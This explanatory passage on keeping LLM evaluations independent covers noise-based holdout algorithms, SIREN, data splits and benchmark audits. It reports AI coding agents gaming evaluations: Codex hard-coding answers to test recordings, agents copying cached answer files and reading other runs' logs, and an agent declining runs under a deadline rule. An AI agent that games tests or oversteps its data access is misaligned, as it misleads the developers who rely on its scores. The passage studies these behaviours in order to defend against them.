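Most of these studies report only a score, so they are better evidence that tuning can inflate scores than that it adds confidently wrong answers. Xia and colleagues report success rates and the share of grading criteria met, Luu reports speed, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues report competition rankings and medals. Smith's benchmark score does not separate refusals from wrong answers either, although Smith mentions that some heavily tuned programs returned no motifs on real data.

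Sah and colleagues come closer, because their agent could hand a customer over to a human, which is a kind of refusal. They counted unnecessary hand-offs separately from cases where the agent failed to make a required change. With the final programs for allocating effort, unnecessary hand-offs fell from 135 to 63 in 585 conversations, and missing changes fell from 133 to 74. Fewer hand-offs are an improvement only if the agent then handles the request correctly, which these two counts don't measure.

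Hassanzadeh Aliabadi counted declined tasks separately. One rule in the collection, which told agents to question non-essential work when a deadline was close, acted as a refusal pattern. During the recreated failures, the agent compared the current date with deadlines in an old copy of the files, concluded that they were close, and declined 7 of 30 runs. Six of those were the only runs testing another rule, about overestimating how long tasks take. If declined runs had counted as runs without the mistake, that second rule would have looked unnecessary, because the agent would have seemed to avoid the mistake with or without it.

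## Algorithms that limit what a holdout reveals

Developers can overfit a system to a holdout set only by using information from that set. Revealing less information in each run, or adding noise to it, reduces how much they can overfit. Several algorithms do this by controlling access to the holdout and returning a less informative answer than the plain score.

Noise can greatly weaken the majority-vote attack, which gained about 6.4 points by combining 400 lists of random guesses. The lists' scores typically differed from 50% by about half a point. If the organisers added noise of about two points to every score, the noise would usually determine whether a list appeared to score above 50%. The same attack would then gain only about 1.6 points, while an honest developer could still recognise a ten-point improvement.

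The organisers also have to limit how many noisy answers they give, because an attacker could otherwise submit nearly identical lists many times and average the noise away.

### Differential privacy

The theory of how much noise to add comes from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one person in it. An algorithm meets the standard if changing a single record barely changes the probability of any output. In a holdout set, a record is one question with its reference answer. If each question barely affects what developers see, they cannot learn enough about it to fit the system to it.

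On 100 questions, one question can move the score by a full point. The usual differential privacy method adds noise with an average size of 10 points to keep the probability of any reported score from changing by more than about 10% when one question changes. On 10,000 questions, one question can move the score by only 0.01 points, so noise with an average size of 0.1 points gives the same protection. Differential privacy therefore barely distorts the score on a large set but makes it almost useless on a small one.

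In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork and colleagues prove that this kind of privacy also prevents overfitting. If a process that meets the standard at level ε picks a system, the probability that its holdout accuracy is wrong by more than ε is at most

$$6e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$$

where n is the number of holdout questions. For an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1,900 questions. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 740 for a system that the developer fixed in advance, so protection against adaptive choices costs a factor of 2.6 here.

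Adding independent noise to every reported score also makes the number of holdout questions needed grow roughly with the square root of the number of adaptive queries, rather than in direct proportion to it. A hundred times as many queries then require about ten times as many questions. Algorithms that do much better exist in theory, but they take impractically long to run.

### Thresholdout

Thresholdout gets around this by answering most queries without revealing much about the holdout. The developer has full access to a training set and can reach the holdout only through the algorithm. For each version of the system, Thresholdout does the following:

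1. It computes the version's score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding a little noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
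5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Without noise in the threshold, a developer could work out the exact holdout score by submitting versions with slightly different training scores and watching when the answer changed.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, on a large enough holdout, every answer is probably within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of holdout questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of queries, but roughly with the square root of the budget. Thousands of queries can therefore add little to the number of holdout questions needed if few of those queries reveal overfitting.

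They tested the algorithm on the data with no signal, where a classifier that was really guessing had reached over 63% accuracy on an ordinary holdout. The threshold was 0.04 and the noise 0.01. A random variable's correlation with the label has a standard error of about 0.01 on each half of the data, so the two correlations usually differed by less than the threshold. In those cases Thresholdout returned the training correlation, and the analyst learned almost nothing about which variables happened to fit the holdout.

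The finished classifier still scored well on the training set, but it had little opportunity to fit the holdout, and Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of its accuracy. When the training and holdout scores were close, Thresholdout returned the training score, so the estimate could be off by up to 4 points.

For case-by-case development, the 100 frozen questions could serve as the training set and the 1,000 exam questions as the holdout. The original system in the invented example scores 60% on both, so Thresholdout returns 60% and deducts nothing from its budget. Adding the thirty answer patterns raises the scores to 90% on the frozen questions and 65.8% on the exam questions, and Thresholdout returns about 66%. After the date-format repair, it returns about 75%, so the developer can now tell the two changes apart.

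However, both queries use up budget. A developer who reads failures and writes a rule for each will push the training score far above the holdout score almost every time. Thresholdout uses the least budget when training scores are already close to holdout scores, so case-by-case patterns are likely to exhaust the budget quickly.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm in 2015 for competition leaderboards, and it needs no training score. It reports a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only when a submission beats the best reported score by more than that step. Otherwise it repeats the best reported score.

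With a step of 2 points, the majority-vote attack gains almost nothing. The first random list scores about 50%, so a later list would need about 52% to change the reported score. That is four standard errors higher on 10,000 answers, and the chance that any of 400 lists reaches it is around 1%. The attacker will almost always see the same score 400 times and be unable to tell which lists to keep.

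Blum and Hardt proved that the reported score stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far. For k submissions and n questions, the worst-case error is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

even if entrants choose every submission in the light of earlier reports. On 10,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this expression by about 10%. It multiplies the plain-score expression, √(k/n), by ten. The Ladder does so well because its reports contain little information: with a step of 2 points, it can announce at most about 50 improvements, however many submissions arrive.

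Because of the cube root, halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as many holdout questions, compared with four times as many for ordinary sampling error. The step also hides small improvements. If a developer makes several half-point gains and keeps them all, the total will eventually exceed the step, but the developer won't know which changes helped.

### One bit per query

Bertran and colleagues reduced the feedback further for their research agents. Their version of the Ladder reports only whether a new model beat the best so far. It has no minimum step, so any improvement counts, but it limits the number of queries and the number of improvements. The researchers must set both limits before the search begins.

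The agent sees only a string of yes-or-no answers, so the number of possible strings limits how many models the search could have produced. The first model always counts as an improvement. By the j-th improvement in at most T queries, the other j − 1 improvements can have come at

$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

different sets of positions. If the error probability allotted to that improvement is δⱼ, the difference between the model's validation accuracy and its true accuracy is at most

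$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

With 5,000 validation cases, 50 queries, at most 7 improvements and 95% overall confidence, splitting the 5% error probability equally among the improvements gives δⱼ = 0.05/7. From the first improvement to the seventh, N grows from 1 to about 14 million, but the limit rises only from 2.4 to 4.7 points because N appears inside a logarithm.

A more precise formula gives a narrower margin when accuracy is high. On CIFAR-10, where the final model got about 94% right, it narrowed the margin from 4.7 points in either direction to 2.5 points below and 2.0 above.

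On all eight tasks, agents with one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full scores, as measured on a separate holdout, with three runs of each kind. Bertran and colleagues suggest that a yes or no was enough because the agents were mostly choosing between quite different strategies with large effects.

One bit of feedback per change is also enough to overfit a small set. The developer who tested ten useless changes on 100 questions needed only a yes or no to keep or drop each one, and gained 7.5 points on average. If each change had instead altered 4% of the answers on a set of 5,000 questions, the same procedure would have inflated the score by only about 1.1 points. In this example, using a larger set reduces overfitting more than limiting the feedback does.

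### Estimating performance after tuning has ended

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method that corrects the results reported after tuning without changing the tuning process. It addresses the winner's curse, which grows with the number of versions a developer has tried.

In a simulation with two equally accurate systems and 500 questions, one team tried 50 versions, the other tried three, and each reported its best score. This inflated the first team's score by 4.0 points and the second's by 1.5, so the first team appeared to have the better system in 94% of comparisons. In a similar simulation with 50 equally good versions, the usual 95% interval around the best-scoring version's score contained the true accuracy only 49% of the time.

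SIREN starts when tuning is over:

1. Freeze a shortlist of the best versions.
2. Take a pool of questions that the tuning did not use, and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every version on one half, and give versions with higher scores more weight.
4. Score every version on the other half, and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

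A version that was lucky on the first half gets extra weight, but its luck does not carry over to the second half. SIREN then calculates a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the questions. This method accounts for each question's effect on both the versions' weights and the final scores.

Zhang and colleagues use weights instead of selecting the best version because the version that scores best can change from split to split when two are nearly tied. In a simulation of such near ties, 95% intervals based on selecting the best version contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. With weights, the intervals contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

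Zhang and colleagues then applied SIREN to mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. They tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models in two ways, with a random search and with DSPy, a tool that writes and selects prompts automatically. The two subjects, eleven models, two tuning methods and four limits on the amount of tuning made 176 cases. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, from a reference they computed by applying SIREN's weighting rule to 100,000 random splits.

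| Questions and tuning method | Winner's score | SIREN's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

SIREN also matched the reference on whether tuning had improved on the default prompt in 167 of the 176 cases, while the winner's score matched it in 109.

These results are less impressive than they look because the reference is SIREN's own rule. In the main experiments, that rule weights each version in proportion to e raised to the power of its score, so a version that scores 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%. The reference is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist. Most of the gap in the table is the winner's lead over that average, and the comparison cannot show how much of that lead was luck.

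When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with a target based on its own rule, the difference almost disappeared. The winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's estimate by 0.24, and both were right about the default prompt in 165 cases. This comparison is also limited, because it treats each version's score on the full pool as its true accuracy and so cannot detect luck in those scores.

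Two smaller experiments tested Qwen3-8B on new law questions. In the first, SIREN estimated that the weighted rule would score 32.69%, and the rule scored 32.03% on questions held back from the whole process. The single version that the tuner picked scored 32.38%, 0.35 points more than the weighted rule. The second experiment repeated the tuning on five development samples. The tuner's picks averaged 35.20%, 0.80 points more than the weighted rule's average of 34.40%.

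SIREN's target was therefore slightly below the accuracy of the version a developer would deploy. The size of the gap is uncertain, since a comparison between one weighted rule and the tuner's repeated picks had a 95% interval from −3.0 to +1.9 points.

A developer who has already chosen one version can avoid this difference by scoring that version once on the separate pool. SIREN is more useful when the same pool must be used both to compare several versions and to measure the result.

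### The guarantees on 100 questions

None of these methods can make a small holdout informative. With 100 cases, the one-bit limit is 17 points instead of 2.4 at the first improvement, and 33 instead of 4.7 at the seventh. The differential privacy formula guarantees only that the error is probably below 22 points. For the Ladder, the cube root of 1/n is 0.22, before accounting for the logarithm and the missing constant.

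SIREN's intervals are narrower because they assume that nobody used the pool during tuning, but they still reflect ordinary sampling error. In simulations with ten versions, the 95% interval was about ±6.5 points with 100 questions and about ±1.4 points with 2,000.

Even with a large holdout set, all of these guarantees concern an average over all questions, so they can hold while a pattern that matches few questions does harm. The library's Sunday pattern matches 1.2% of questions. Even if every answer it gave were wrong, it could change the share of wrong answers by at most 1.2 points, which is half the one-bit limit for the first improvement on 5,000 cases.

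### Choosing what to average

A guarantee about accuracy does not cover the number of wrong answers. For the thirty answer patterns, one-bit feedback on exam accuracy would correctly indicate an improvement, even though wrong answers nearly doubled.

The developer can solve this by changing what the algorithm averages. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, the original system averages 0.750 on the exam. With the patterns, it averages 0.733, so the one-bit feedback now shows no improvement. This score is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, and it stays between 0 and 1, as the formula requires.

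Thresholdout can track the share of wrong answers as a separate query. With the patterns, that share is 10% on the frozen set and 19.2% on the exam. A 4-point threshold would expose this gap, but a 10-point threshold would usually hide it by returning 10%. Tracking wrong answers and coverage separately, each as a share of all questions, is simpler than tracking the error rate among answers, because that rate's denominator changes with the number of questions answered.

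Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout but limits how many times the answer can be yes. A developer could use it as an alarm that goes off when a system answers more than 15% of 1,000 holdout questions wrong. The thirty patterns, at 19.2%, would set it off. On fresh questions, a system with a true error rate of 10% would set it off by chance less than once in a million tests. If the developer allows at most three alarms, Dwork and colleagues' theorem limits the chance of a false alarm on the fiftieth test to about one in 48.

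### Reading the failures

The proofs all assume that information from the holdout reaches the system only through the algorithm's answers. With one-bit feedback, the answers up to the seventh improvement carry at most about 24 bits, while a list of which cases failed can carry up to 5,000. If a developer opens that list once, the guarantee no longer holds, even if every later query goes through the algorithm.

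Bertran and colleagues therefore kept the validation examples out of the agents' workspace rather than relying on instructions to stay away from them. The agents could submit models only through a program that returned the permitted feedback. The agents that trained on validation data could do so only because the researchers had removed this barrier.

SIREN has the same weakness between rounds of tuning. If a developer reads the failures in its pool, writes new patterns and runs SIREN again, the second shortlist depends on the pool. Splitting the pool into new halves does not help, because the new patterns already contain information from both halves.

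## Working rules for keeping an evaluation independent

Held-out questions can shape a system even if their answers never enter its training data. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) gives an example from a program that recognises songs in live recordings of the band Goose. Suppose the developer tests it on held-out concerts and finds that it often confuses two songs. The developer listens to both, adds a measure of rhythm, changes a threshold and runs the same concerts again. The score may rise partly because the program now fits those concerts, even though it was never trained on their labels.

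Smaller decisions have the same effect. A developer might exclude very short tracks after seeing them lower the score, pursue a hypothesis because it looked promising on the holdout set, or stop working when the score looks good enough.

A holdout set loses its independence only for the systems and claims that its results influenced. As Meiklejohn points out, a concert used to tune the song recogniser can still help with an unrelated study of crowd noise. But it can't independently test that recogniser again, or any later version that inherits the tuned threshold. Deleting the score or asking a different agent to rerun the test doesn't restore that independence.

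### Routes that agents find

An AI agent that reads a failure report and proposes the next change carries information from the evaluation into the system, just as a person would. It may also find ways to do this that nobody planned.

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs that identify Quran verses from error-prone transcripts of recitations. In the first study, the agents tuned their programs on the same recordings used to score them, and the failure report listed the expected verses. The three programs by OpenAI's Codex contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, many of them answers to particular recordings, while the three by Anthropic's Claude Code contained none.

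In a second study, the researchers held out 107 of the 258 recordings and told the agents so. They also removed the expected verses from the failure reports and isolated the runs from each other. None of the new programs contained verse numbers. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, the experiment can't show which of them stopped the memorising.

The researchers gave each later run a fresh copy of the project with no history, no logs and no held-out file. They did this because one Codex run had used a shared version-control database to read logs from the first study and another agent's unfinished program, and Claude Code had twice saved notes for "future runs on this repo". The instructions had not forbidden either action.

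Old results can also leak the expected answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that copied the answers from cached evaluation files. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract questions, whereas the same system scored 68.1% without access to files. The perfect score exposed the copying because one faulty case required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. Wahi now plants a case like this in each set and investigates if an agent passes it.

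### Keeping related cases together

A random split can fail even if no question appears on both sides. In the first version of Meiklejohn's project, each row was a pair of performances. No row was in both the training and the held-out data, but the same performance could be in both, paired with a different performance in each.

Splitting by file would have been no better, because several recordings of one concert may be in different formats and cut at different points. Splitting by song would put the same night's crowd, venue and sound mix on both sides of the split. Meiklejohn now groups recordings by performance and by show before assigning them, and looks for near-duplicates as well as identical files.

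Medical researchers face the same problem when they take several samples from one patient. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for science that uses machine learning, recommends keeping all of a patient's samples on the same side of a split. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) found reviews from 17 fields that together identified 329 papers with mistakes of this general kind. Information leaking from test data was a problem in all 17 fields.

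For a question-answering system, related cases may be rewordings of one question, questions about one document, or messages from one customer. If "When does Northgate shut on Sunday?" is a development case, "Northgate Sunday closing time?" shouldn't be in the holdout set as a test of unfamiliar questions.

The right unit to split by depends on the claim, though. Library users ask the same things repeatedly, so a test without familiar questions would be harder than the system's daily work. A developer should split by date and leave the repeats in to estimate how the system will do next month, or split by subject to find out how it handles new subjects.

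### Files derived from held-out data

Files computed from held-out data carry information from it, so they need the same restrictions as the data itself. This includes files that contain a threshold chosen from held-out results, a list ranked by those results, or an average used to normalise the data.

Meiklejohn's project deleted 1,120 derived files, most of them features and summaries computed from the audio. Only some came from the faulty split. The rest came from a second experiment that had no leak but used a bad definition of a musical jam. The surviving records don't show how many came from each.

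The leak had passed an automatic check that compared a stored value with one recalculated from a cached file. The two matched because both came from the same contaminated computation. Such a check can show that files agree with each other, but not that they are independent of the test data.

### A procedure for one release

Meiklejohn gives each group of recordings an explicit role. The table adapts the idea to a system that developers improve with patterns.

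| Role | What the people and agents tuning the system see | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Questions, answers and failures | Finding causes and writing patterns |
| Monitoring | Only a total score | Noticing overfitting during tuning |
| Hidden exam | Nothing until the new version is frozen | Comparing the new version with the old one |
| Regression test | Everything | Catching old failures that return |

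A release then takes six steps:

1. Assign every case a role before running the system on it, and keep related cases together.
2. Write patterns only from development cases.
3. Freeze the old version, the new version and the scoring rule, including any penalty for wrong answers.
4. Run both versions on the hidden exam.
5. Record which versions ran, when, and who saw the results.
6. Decide whether to release the new version. Then open the failures and move the exam's cases to development or regression tests.

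In the second step, the developer still has to avoid patterns that fit only the development cases. Wahi suggests asking whether a rule would still be correct if every case in the set were replaced. A limit on contract length passes this test if it comes from a professional standard, but not if the developer inferred it from three failed cases that happened to exceed it. The wording may be the same either way, so the developer has to record where each rule came from.

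Freezing is easier to verify with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. In the fourth step, the developer should repeat a run only if something broke. *ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, recommends this rule for its public leaderboard. A version tuned in response to a low score must be a new submission, labelled as tuned or exposed.

Records matter because people forget which data they have used. During the work for *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), a check showed that the questions in a supposedly untouched test had already been used earlier in the project. The researchers stopped the run and reported those questions as "held out" instead of "sealed", their label for data untouched until the final evaluation.

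Once held-out results guide a revision, they count as development feedback, and the revision needs a fresh held-out evaluation. Developers will be most tempted to skip that last step. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to agents that design training data.

Even choosing between finished versions by their held-out scores makes the holdout set somewhat less independent. Askarbekuly and colleagues compared their candidate programs' held-out scores and put the best one into production. They acknowledge that its score is therefore not an independent final evaluation.

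Old exam cases remain useful as regression tests, but their pass rate is little guide to accuracy on new questions. A system should pass nearly all the old cases because developers have had the chance to fix every failure.

### Showing the tuning agents only a total score

Wahi describes a tuning loop that keeps a monitoring set throughout. Four AI agents divide the work of improving a prompt:

- A critic reads the failed training cases and diagnoses the cause.
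- An optimiser drafts a small edit.
- A teacher judges whether the edit is general and clear.
- An orchestrator runs the tests and applies the edit.

The critic, the optimiser and the teacher see only training cases and have no tools for opening files. The orchestrator also runs the held-out cases, but takes only the total score from them and never reads the individual failures. It can open files, so this restriction depends on it following the protocol.

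The loop keeps an edit if the training score doesn't fall. The held-out score doesn't affect that decision, but the orchestrator records a warning if the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't. If the developers change their approach because of the warning, the held-out cases have influenced the system, though a total score reveals much less than a list of failures.

On the largest set, with 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones, the training score rose by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5. Wahi argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence and are evidence that the improvement carries over to new cases.

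Nineteen held-out cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. Each case is worth 5.3 points, so the held-out gain was a net two cases, compared with nine in training. The nearest possible gains were 5.3 and 15.8 points, so the close match between the held-out gain of 10.5 and the training gain of 11.1 is partly an accident of the set's size. Each result also came from a single run, and Wahi reports that rerunning an unchanged system typically moved the result by up to one case.

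If the edits had no real effect and exactly two held-out cases changed, both changes would still be improvements one time in four. If half the training gain was overfitting, the true gain on new cases would be 5.5 points. The held-out set would then still show a gain of two or more cases about 28% of the time, assuming no cases got worse. Distinguishing an 11-point gain from a 5.5-point gain would take at least 120 held-out cases.

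The result makes a large loss on new cases unlikely. Wahi's other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, and Wahi treats those scores as a check for gross failures.

### What to report

A report on the hidden exam should give the correct, wrong and refused counts for both versions, and how many questions moved from one category to another. When the change adds answer patterns, the report should also separate the questions that match a new trigger from the rest.

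| Exam questions | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 that match a pattern, before | 30 | 20 | 150 |
| 200 that match a pattern, after | 88 | 112 | 0 |
| 800 that match no pattern, before and after | 570 | 80 | 150 |

The patterns are right on only 44% of the questions they affect. The overall accuracy of 65.8% doesn't show this because most questions match no pattern. The 800 unmatched questions also serve as a control. If their results had changed, something other than the patterns would have differed between the two runs.

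A combined score can depend on very few cases. Askarbekuly and colleagues added three kinds of error into one score, where lower is better. One kind was failing to reject a recording that wasn't a recitation. The held-out set had only two such recordings, so a single failure added 0.5. One Codex program made that mistake, which raised Codex's average from 0.085 to 0.251. Claude Code averaged 0.121 with or without the rejection component, so that one failure put Codex behind. The mistake may matter a lot to users, but two recordings are too few to measure how often it happens.

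### How large the exam must be

The thirty patterns raised the share of wrong answers on the exam from 10% to 19.2%. If the developer treats the two runs as independent samples of n questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.192 \times 0.808}{n}}$$

With 1,000 questions the standard error is 1.6 points, so the rise of 9.2 points is 5.9 standard errors and almost certainly real. With 100 questions the standard error is 5.0 points, so the same rise is only 1.9 standard errors. The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to +19 points, and a developer who nearly doubled the number of wrong answers could report no significant change.

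Comparing the two versions question by question is more sensitive, and it is valid here because nobody wrote the patterns from exam questions. On the full exam, 100 questions became wrong and 8 stopped being wrong. By this comparison, the rise in wrong answers is 9.2 standard errors on 1,000 questions and 2.9 on 100. A developer who keeps the result of each question can detect the overall harm with a small exam.

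A test on 100 questions can't show which patterns are to blame. The thirty patterns match 200 of the 1,000 questions, an average of just under seven each. On 100 questions, they would match about 20, and if each pattern were equally likely to match, about half would match nothing.

### Objections about cost and learning

New test cases cost money, and developers can't use the cases in a hidden test set for diagnosis. Meiklejohn acknowledges that this makes clean evaluation expensive for small projects, which can't create a new test set after each disappointing result.

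But a system already in use keeps receiving new questions. Meiklejohn tests frozen versions on future concerts, and a library could likewise draw each exam from the questions that arrive after a version is frozen. Researchers can sometimes wait to assemble a test from past data as well. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) assembled its holdout data, covering 2017 to 2025, only after an agent had finished searching for a forecasting method. The agent had no holdout file to find, though with internet access it could in principle have collected the data itself.

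Writing reference answers usually takes more work than collecting questions, but a developer who only wants to measure a change doesn't need a reference answer for every question. If the patterns are ordinary code, questions that match no trigger get the same answer as before. The developer can collect 1,000 new questions, check which ones match a trigger and, if 200 do, have someone write reference answers for only those. This gives the same estimate of how many correct and wrong answers the patterns add as writing all 1,000 would, but it doesn't measure the system's overall accuracy. For a change to a prompt, which may affect any answer, the developer can run both versions and grade only the questions where their outputs differ.

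Running the tests can also take a long time. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis agent at Meta whose 519-question benchmark took about three hours per run. The company ran it at least 574 times in 52 days. By choosing 100 questions that covered the range of difficulty, She and Lin estimated the full score with an average error of 2.65 points. A method that picked 200 questions one at a time, based on the answers so far, reduced the error to 1.03 points.

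This saves computing time but doesn't make the evaluation more independent. The shorter test estimates the score on the same 519 questions, so if repeated tuning has inflated that score, an accurate estimate will be inflated too. A team could use the shorter test for daily work and put some of the saved computing time toward new exam cases.

Hiding the exam's failures mostly delays learning from them, because developers can read them after the release decision. Until then, they can still read every development failure. Progress is also possible with limited feedback. In their second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues removed the expected answers from the failure reports, yet the best program had a held-out error score of 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the company's handwritten software. That software was not built for this scoring rule, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

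Sometimes the delay isn't acceptable. If the exam shows that a medical system recommends a dangerous dose, the developers should read the case and fix the error at once. They then need new cases to measure the repaired version, but that is a small burden compared with leaving the error in place.

### Secrecy between institutions

An outside evaluator that tests a company's model normally has to send its questions to the company's servers. The company may promise not to keep them, but the evaluator can't easily check. The company could instead give the evaluator the model, but it has commercial reasons not to.

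In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a test in which neither side had to reveal its material (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. A 2024 trial had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

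*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The method relies on a secure enclave, a computing environment whose processor encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

1. One party starts the enclave, which produces a signed code identifying the software it runs. Both parties check the code.
2. The company uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its prompts, both encrypted.
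3. Each party reviews and approves the program that will run, although some parts may stay hidden.
4. The enclave runs the program and sends the results to whichever party or parties they agreed on in advance.

AVERI used prompts that no model had processed, and its own staff decrypted and graded the responses. This strongly protects against the prompts entering a later model's training data.

The pilot still required trust. AVERI knew it couldn't check all the code and accepted this, because Gemini depended on Google's own software and rewriting it for inspection would have taken too much work. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now a greater obstacle than computing costs.

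Double-blind testing alone can't prevent adaptive reuse, because the company can still tune its model to any scores it receives. The parties therefore have to limit the number of tests or replace the prompts.

Keeping a benchmark private may not keep it useful for long. The few private benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined had saturated about as much as the public ones. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated.

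Saturation is not itself overfitting. Akhtar and colleagues' measure of saturation is deliberately cautious about large tests because it replaces the number of questions with its square root, so a test of 10,000 questions is treated as if it had 100. If the best model scored 92% and the fifth-best 89%, the difference would be about 7 standard errors by the ordinary formula, but only 0.7 by theirs. A benchmark they class as saturated may therefore still distinguish the leading models.

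### An independent exam can measure the wrong thing

A hidden test set can have wrong reference answers or test something other than what its users care about. Meiklejohn's second experiment identified improvised jams with a ninety-second rule, which labelled several minutes of composed music as a jam. Perfectly isolating the test data would have made the score more reliable, but it would still have measured the wrong thing.

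Such faults are hard to remove even from a carefully checked benchmark, as SWE-bench Verified shows. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 programming problems and keeping 500. In February 2026, the company announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI gave two reasons. First, it had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many tests rejected working solutions because they required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. The second reason was contamination. Because the problems came from public code, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some of them.

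Both faults can make a score misleading, but they are separate from overfitting to the holdout through repeated tuning, which can do the same. Contaminated models may also have an advantage on the faulty problems. In one case, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a parameter it had memorized from the software's history. The tests required that parameter, but the description didn't.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates the withdrawal to July 2026, five months after the recommendation.

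The best score on those tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% were broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Those passes are poor evidence of skill, because some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered the unstated requirement.

Ganhotra argues that every published score should explain how people checked the benchmark, what they removed and how they limited leaks. Where part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, developers should publish a separate score for that part. Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't inspect. A hidden exam has the same weakness, so someone who doesn't tune the system needs permission to read it and check the answers.

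That reviewer should look at passes as well as failures. OpenAI chose its 138 problems because a model often failed them, which helps to find tests that reject correct solutions but is a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones. Yu and colleagues found many tests that accept wrong solutions by writing stronger tests. If a developer corrects the reference answers only where the new version failed, its score can only rise. To keep the comparison fair, the reviewer should check a random sample of all the answers without knowing which version gave them, then regrade both versions.
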